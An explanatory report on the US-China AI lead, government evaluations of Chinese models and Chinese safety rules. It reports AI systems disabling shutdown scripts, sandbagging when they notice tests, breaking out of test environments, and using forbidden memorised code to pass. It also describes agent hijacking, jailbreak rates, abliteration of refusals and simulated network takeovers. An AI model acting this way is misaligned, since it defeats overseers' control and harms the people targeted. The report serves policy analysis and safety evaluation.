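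The second way is to give a new Chinese model a set of problems and look up when an American model first did as well. CAISI has run its own tests comparing DeepSeek's V4 with American models. The result depends on the problems chosen, since a model can be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking. Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests.

Tests also usually compare publicly available models. American companies hold back some of their best systems, so the gap between the two countries' released models may be smaller than the gap between the models they have built. This matters more now that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold, because Chinese developers may appear to catch up with Anthropic even if they are no closer to the models it uses internally. The gap in released models is the useful one for estimating when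 criminals will get a dangerous ability. The gap in unreleased models matters more for judging whether American developers have enough of a lead to pause, but outsiders have the least information about it.

### What eight months is worth

McGuire writes that the hacking abilities of AI models double every four months. Fudan University, in a discussion of Anthropic's proposals, cites the same rate for the length of task that a model can complete reliably, which grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours. If that rate holds and China is eight months, or two doublings, behind, the best Chinese model will be able to manage a three-hour task when the best American one can manage a 12-hour task.

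Suppose an American model becomes able to do something dangerous on 1 January 2027, such as planning and carrying out an attack on a hospital network without help. Chinese developers would reach the same capability at the beginning of September 2027, or in July 2028 or January 2029 with McGuire's longer lead.

| Lead | Doublings | American advantage | China reaches the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
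| 8 months | 2 | 4 times | September 2027 |
| 18 months | 4.5 | About 23 times | July 2028 |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | January 2029 |

A hospital that has to replace its software cares about the last column, however impressive the advantage column looks. Eight months is enough to repair many known flaws and warn the people most at risk. It is probably not enough to work out how to keep control of a system more capable than its makers, and nobody knows whether 24 months would be enough.

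The example assumes that the lead stays the same length when progress speeds up, but it might shrink or grow. If a follower always needs two doublings to catch up, and AI-written research cuts the doubling time from four months to two, the lead falls from eight months to four even though neither country has done anything wrong. Alternatively, the country whose AI speeds up its research first might pull away. Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors makes this more than a theoretical possibility. It also weakens the idea of a comfortable lead, because the leader would have its largest advantage just when it had the strongest reason to stop and check its systems.

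An American lead is also less reassuring about loss of control than about misuse, because it makes the first system that its developers can't control more likely to be American. That is good if the developers have used the extra months on safety, but if they have used them to get further ahead, the accident just happens sooner and in the United States.

### Whether anyone will spend the lead

Anthropic has gone furthest. Amodei announced at the end of November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse. It bars any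 newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes these steps and some hostile reactions to them.

This is a real commitment, and it would put Anthropic at a disadvantage against close rivals. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But six weeks is a small part of what McGuire hopes to gain, and would reduce an eight-month lead to about six and a half months. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay itself and can change its mind.

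Other companies have promised less. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, and Altman agreed to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. Altman also told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would too. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

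Anthropic can't treat the American lead over China as its own, as Google's releases illustrate. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic paused for eight months, it would still be ahead of China or level with it, but well behind OpenAI and Google. The American companies could use the whole lead for a pause only if they paused together, either by agreement or because a law made them. Amodei prefers regulation of all the American frontier companies because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. In June he had already published a policy essay in which he worried that governments were at least a year behind the technology, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing alongside it.

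Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that such a law would let incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce it. Vance made a similar point about incumbents in Paris. This objection is a fair reason to write the law carefully, perhaps by exempting small developers, but it leaves open how else the lead could be used for safety.

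The federal government has not committed to using the lead either. The Action Plan offers money for safety research but asks no company to wait, and Trump has never said how far ahead America would need to be before companies could. He seems to believe that the lead must not shrink. A government that held to this strictly could never give up any of its lead to wait, so "winning first" would make people safer only by giving early warning. The remark about guardrails leaves open the possibility that he would accept a shorter lead. If so, a waiting period that left America several months ahead ought to be acceptable to him.

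### How leads shrink

McGuire accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks" on American models. In distillation, a developer tries to copy a stronger model's abilities by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The developer still needs chips, but it avoids much of the original developer's trial and error. American companies can ban suspicious customers, but it is hard to keep one country's developers out while serving the whole world.

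Distillation weakens the case for relying on a lead, but it also gives American companies less reason to fear slowing down. If Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American models, it will slow when American companies release less. Anthropic's hold on new models would then slow its followers too, and a six-week delay would shorten the lead by less than six weeks. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

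Open weights shorten a lead in a different way, by giving a dangerous ability to everyone and not only to the developer and the Chinese state. In the example above, American defenders have until September 2027 to prepare for Chinese hackers, and for all other hackers too if the model is open. The Action Plan encourages American companies to publish open models so that they become the world's standard, and Chinese developers can download those as easily as anyone else. Companies decide whether to publish, and the best American models have mostly stayed closed, so this aim does not yet conflict much with the plan's aim of staying ahead, but it would if a company published a model close to the frontier.

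The chip controls may also make Chinese AI less safe. A developer with too few chips has to choose between training, serving customers and testing, and testing is the easiest to cut because customers do not see it. Alexander's figures help to show why this would be worse in China. A $25 million testing programme costs 0.1% as much as a $25 billion training run but 5% as much as a $500 million one. Testing the full range of a model's abilities also uses chips that could be earning money. So the policy that gives American developers time to be careful might leave Chinese developers less able to be careful. If they then release their models with open weights, the consequences will reach other countries too.

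This is a reason to look closely at how Chinese companies test their models, but only a weak reason to sell them chips. A company that received more chips might well use them all to train a larger model. Most of the documents and incident reports that make up good safety practice require no chips, and the basic tests for dangerous abilities are cheap enough that a determined regulator could insist on them.

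### Whether the race fulfils itself

Another reply to the argument for winning first is that it creates the race. If American leaders keep saying that whoever wins AI wins everything, Chinese leaders may come to believe them, put more money into catching up and tell their own safety advocates to be quiet. American leaders will then point to China's efforts as proof that they were right.

Alexander's description of Chinese strategy gives this argument some force. He thinks most Chinese leaders, except DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, do not believe in superintelligence. In his account, they plan to stay a year or two behind the best American models, spend about a decade building up a chip industry, and concentrate on using AI in the economy and the military. Leaders who expected the first superintelligent system to decide everything would be unlikely to accept that lag. If he is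 right, American companies have been rushing to beat a country with a longer-term plan, and had more room to be careful than they believed. He also notes that people in China are debating whether they can prioritize safety without losing to America, so American caution might strengthen those who favor caution there.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in the United States and other democracies coordinate first, with some international coordination, including with China, to follow. According to Alberto, Global Times called this an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and exclude China from global AI governance. The newspaper represents one part of the Chinese system and would probably have attacked most proposals from an American AI company. But Amodei also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and a Chinese reader could reasonably connect them with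 his proposal. The argument that a lead buys time has an inherent weakness, because Beijing sees the effort to keep China behind as certain and immediate but has only someone else's promise that the time will be used for safety.

Rhetoric about a race is only partly to blame for the competition. China would want advanced AI for its economy and armed forces whatever Americans said, and American chip controls have probably done more than rhetoric to persuade Beijing that it must build its own industry. American companies also have many reasons to hurry that are unrelated to China. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. If the superpower race ended, Google would still be trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic. The China argument matters here mainly because it is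 the argument most often used against laws that could slow all three companies at once.

No one has tested how Beijing would respond to an American offer to slow down. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also". If he described Xi's view correctly, both presidents were content to let their companies carry on, and neither had asked the other to stop.

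## Tests of Chinese models

The claim that Chinese models matter less because they trail American ones holds only if the lag is long enough to be useful and a trailing model cannot yet do much harm. By mid-2026, American and British government testers put the lag at four to eight months, depending on the model and the task. They also found that a Chinese model well behind the leaders could sometimes take over a small simulated company network on its own.

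### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, as the AI Action Plan required. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

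DeepSeek did much worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. CAISI tried this in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions.

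CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. People often quote this result alongside the hijacking result, although hijacking mostly harms the model's user and jailbreaking lets the user harm someone else.

The evaluation also measured political bias by asking the models politically sensitive questions and checking their answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, though the underlying percentages are less striking. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared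 with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Language also mattered when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then.

### How far behind the models are

In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

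P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points, so that a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

10<sup>(1,260 − 800) / 400</sup> ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

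In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public. The gap varied by subject, with V4 Pro nearly matching GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a test of abstract reasoning.

Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which narrowed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable overall as a model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported similar results from the institute's own tests. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

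| Chinese model | Tester | What it tested | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
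| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Tests of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, partly answered this question in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits, meaning working code that uses a software flaw to break in. On a test using flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

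Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so tests of the same model by others are useful. In an assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 weaker at running a whole operation. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. GLM-5.3 has apparently caught up with Mythos Preview at turning certain flaws into exploits, but it is still well behind the best models at planning and carrying out a long attack.

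### Whether a trailing model is a safe one

Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who was in Geneva in 2024, thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is the wrong thing to measure. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), his study for the Center for a New American Security, examines the models of seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. (His summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance.) He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyberattack unaided threatens Americans whether or not an American system is better at it. Officials who watch only the ranking will relax when the American lead grows and despair when it shrinks, without knowing what to defend.

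Remler wants officials to ask what each model can do, and for whom. The Chinese state might use it for military planning, censorship or espionage. The model might also spread abroad, where criminals and hostile governments could use it and foreign companies could come to depend on it. In June he concluded from public benchmarks, developers' documents, threat reports and Chinese military purchasing records that Chinese models could help with individual stages of a cyberattack but still needed human guidance for complicated ones. He expected that sometime in 2026 they would reach the next level, at which they would meaningfully speed up an attacker's work.

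Some supporting evidence came about a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Moonshot's new model started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

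A one-in-ten success rate sounds reassuring until someone tries repeatedly. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 of them will probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.90

UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. This calculation favours the attacker. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first or second attempt, so small organisations with poor security are more likely victims.

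A possible example from outside the laboratory comes from South Korea, where attackers breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public accounts that the attackers used a Chinese open-source tool for finding security weaknesses, powered at least partly by a DeepSeek model. If those accounts are right, a model can be useful against large banks without being the most capable in the world. The accounts don't establish how much of the work the model did, or whether the attackers could have managed with an older one.

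Remler is right that Chinese models aren't necessarily safe just because they trail the leading ones. But he plays down the gap too much, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became widely available.

Remler also writes in his study that Western researchers and regulators have concentrated so heavily on American developers that they have given Chinese ones "a free pass". By June, he notes, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late. Complaints of Western neglect usually come from people who want to cooperate with China, but Remler opposes relying on Beijing's idea of AI safety.

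He recommended publishing an assessment within 72 hours of each release. CAISI has not met that target, but it has become faster. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after the model's release, while CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 results seven days after that model came out.

### What open weights change

The Kimi K3 assessment, published four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, warned that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot still released the weights, under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. Testing gave other countries a warning, but nobody outside China could stop the release.

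A company that keeps its model closed trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also relies on filters, monitoring staff and the power to ban customers. Those added protections run on the company's own servers, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. Downloaders can also remove the trained refusals. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. The House committees put the cost of removing the model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

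Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Pogorelec (2026) also reported this in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

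Z.ai wrote in its notes on *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to reject malicious tasks, and gave selected partners early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

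The delay was a sensible precedent but did little to reduce the risk. Two weeks gives defenders little time to repair their software, and the screening and monitoring could not cover copies of the weights on other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their most capable hacking models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that their restrictions are permanent, at least in that organisations must register, whereas Z.ai's lasted only until the release. If somebody discovers a more dangerous ability in GLM-5.3 next year, Z.ai can withdraw its own service but cannot recall the copies.

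Open weights also have advantages, which UK AISI sets out alongside the risks. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, no company can change or discontinue it, and researchers can examine its internal workings. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to search for flaws too. An equally capable open model from an American company would bring the same advantages and the same irreversible risk, but in 2026 Chinese companies are publishing the strongest open models.

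This makes the gap between countries less important than the gap between closed and open models. As long as the best American models stay closed, a Chinese company decides when everyone gets access to a dangerous ability. A government that cares about misuse therefore has an interest in how Moonshot and Z.ai decide on releases.

### Use abroad and the European rules

Chinese models matter more if many people outside China use them. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000%, or roughly elevenfold, between January and September 2025, according to NIST. But a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. Downloads are also a poor measure of use.

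The House committees spent seven months looking for better evidence, taking documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also admitted that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports, for example, that Cursor built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one.

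The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They want American companies to offer competitive open models, which might reduce dependence on China but would not prevent misuse, because criminals could download those too. The committees also mention that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They present this as a danger to American customers who rely on the models, but it would also limit foreign attackers' access.

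The European Union's AI Act binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, so it covers Z.ai as well as OpenAI. The Act exempts developers from some duties if they release a model under a free and open licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

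That gives the EU a way to ask a Chinese company about its safety work, which CAISI cannot do by testing a downloaded copy. However, the Act works only if the company wants European customers. It might influence how Z.ai prepares its next model, but it cannot remove copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, and a model's noncompliance with European law would not deter someone planning to use it to attack a bank.

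### Objections to the American tests

CAISI has made it easy for critics to say that its evaluations serve a commercial rivalry. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a congressman used the findings to argue for banning DeepSeek on devices. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and notes that the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

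The editors of the Chinese journal 文化纵横 go further in their introduction to a translation of Remler's study, in 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). They write that these supposed threats ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China, and that the United States has itself used other countries' dependence on its software as a weapon, for instance against Russia. The point about dependence is fair, but it is not evidence of whether GLM-5.3 refuses to write an exploit.

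A tester with an interest in the result can still measure correctly, and CAISI took steps to do so. It ran the Chinese models on servers it rented itself and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup. It has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message. V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks designed for it. The GLM-5.2 result makes the "12 times" figure out of date as a description of Chinese models in general. Remler was still using the figure in June 2026, about DeepSeek alone, although it came from a model that DeepSeek had since replaced.

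A better objection is that CAISI's security and safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 left the American companies' extra filters switched on but added none to the Chinese models. CAISI did this to reproduce what a person would face when running each model. That makes the comparison useful for predicting which model a criminal will choose, but not for deciding which company is more careful, because Z.ai may protect its own online service with filters that CAISI never tested. Some of the apparent difference between American and Chinese models comes from comparing closed models with open ones.

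GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven, which a single safety score would mostly hide. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking questions, even when a jailbreak was used. But it never refused when asked to develop exploits step by step as an agent, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

Mixing censorship with safety causes a similar problem. A model's answers about Taiwan matter to a newspaper that uses it to summarise the news, but they don't show whether it would help someone attack a power station. CAISI did report the two separately in 2025, and it left political bias out of its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An article in Just Security proposes one testing standard for American and foreign models, which would address much of the complaint about rivalry. However, the standard would also measure ideological alignment with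 a foreign adversary, a test that American models are very unlikely to fail.

American models can also be misused. In 2025, the American reference models still answered 8% of malicious requests under the jailbreak. Remler cites an Anthropic report that an attacker, probably Chinese, had used the company's model to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Anthropic could detect the attacker using its closed model, but could not have done so if the attacker had been running GLM-5.3 on its own computers.

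### Loss of control

CAISI's published results on Chinese models still include little about loss of control. Remler sets the subject aside because it is not unique to China, which is reasonable in a study of threats from the Chinese state.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on its ability to find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on code it remembered from training. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to do this, but it repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. A tester who checked only the answers would have rated the model highly. Pogorelec reports that closed models had also relied on memorised code, so the behaviour is not unique to Chinese models.

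Chinese models are also getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing to noticing almost as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Good behaviour is weak evidence if the model suspects a test, so any single test of loss of control, whoever runs it, is less convincing.

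Chinese organisations have partly filled the gap. In 2026, Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, has tested the safety of coding models. Western analysts already trust some of this work, since Remler's charts of hacking ability draw partly on Concordia AI's standardised tests.

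Because GLM-5.3 has open weights, CAISI and UK AISI can download it, examine its internal workings during a test, and try to find out whether it behaves differently when it does not detect that it is being tested. They would not need Z.ai's cooperation or an agreement with Beijing, but the results could make Z.ai's next model safer only if Z.ai read them.

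## Chinese safety rules, company commitments and research

Western testers can learn a lot about a Chinese model by downloading it, but they cannot learn how carefully its developer worked or what checks the Chinese state required. The claim that China is not serious about AI safety is mostly about that care and those requirements, and it is truer of some Chinese organisations than others. The state's binding rules mainly cover what chatbots say. Companies have promised more safety work than they have shown evidence of doing. Chinese researchers study the most serious risks in some detail, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

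### What a developer must do before release

A Chinese company has to satisfy the government before it offers a chatbot to the public, and American federal law has no general requirement of this kind. The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. TC260, the national standards committee, set out the tests in 2024 and turned them into a national standard in 2025. A developer goes through roughly these steps:

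1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts a sample of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It checks refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
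4. It sends the results to the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials test the model themselves before the regulator registers it.
5. After launch, it must remove illegal content when it finds any, correct the model and tell the authorities.

The first group of risks on TC260's list is content that violates "core socialist values". The others are discrimination, commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. TC260 set no pass mark for the deception and self-copying that it tells developers to watch for. When the committee finished its first national standards on AI security, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that they still dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

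A model can pass these tests and still be easy to misuse. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes using simple jailbreaks to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give accurate instructions for making drugs and weapons, and asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI lags on something so basic. One likely reason is that the question bank mostly tests answers to straightforward questions, while jailbreaks are designed to get harmful answers from models that handle those questions properly.

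The timing of the checks is a bigger problem for preventing loss of control. A developer must register a service before offering it to the Chinese public, but the Interim Measures do not cover research or internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal exercise, and a Chinese developer could have the same kind of accident before it had to register anything. The checks also do not cover copies of a model that people abroad download and run themselves.

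### How far policy reaches beyond content

Chinese officials have nevertheless been writing about loss of control for more than two years. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety governance framework drawn up under the CAC's guidance. According to the framework, no one could rule out that future AI would obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

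In the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, the drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that they also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported.

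The remedies in the 2025 framework were much weaker than its warnings. It acknowledged that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, but, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, it only called for developers and regulators to assess more carefully how flaws spread from open-source models. The framework was also guidance, not law. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC became cautious about making new binding rules and has kept its influence partly through TC260's yearly updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

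The latest update, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September and is far more concrete. TC260 describes models disabling their shutdown scripts, performing worse on purpose when they notice a test, and breaking out of test environments into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these sounds much like the Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company. It says AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the technology advances beyond their ability to predict and control it. It also criticizes both closed and open release, because outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards and users can remove an open model's.

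An American safety researcher could agree with nearly all of this. But TC260 calls innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI. More importantly, the framework does not require companies to do more as their models become more capable, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

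Advice on agents is the most likely to become law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that early in 2026 a popular agent called OpenClaw prompted warnings from several Chinese agencies, and TC260 set up an AI safety working group. TC260 then published a 90-page study of agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The study lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them within one to two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and one failure setting off others. But the study also recommends limits on what agents may do alone and ways for people to step in.

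In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and wanted users to keep the final say over agents' decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard.

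"Operational loss of control" is a narrower idea than that of a system resisting its makers. It would cover an agent that deletes a company's files by mistake. Some precautions help in both cases, including narrow permissions, good records and a reliable way to interrupt the agent. They would help much less against a model that had learned to hide what it was doing.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final, binding rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Concordia AI thinks the effect will depend on details that standards bodies have yet to write. A committee inside a company may approve whatever the company wants, but the rules do cover projects that the registration system misses.

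Other Chinese law on AI has changed little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that TC260's guide to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, but two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that it was too early for one.

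CAICT, the state-affiliated institute that tests Chinese models, gave another reason for doubt when it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Near-term likelihood is useful for deciding where to send inspectors this year, but it is a poor way to rank a disaster that would be very large and might take years to prepare for.

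CAICT made that judgement before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and officials have sounded more worried since. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. CAICT has also extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. The ranking therefore probably understates official concern in late 2026, although the government has not yet issued a binding rule on frontier models.

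### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT. The text closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from around the world made at the Seoul summit that May. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, companies renewed the Chinese commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, adding slightly more about international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign the second time.

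DeepSeek's absence would mean little by itself, because the company had signed nearly the same text seven months earlier. Signatories' later conduct is better evidence, and so far it is discouraging. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had not published a framework in mid-2026.

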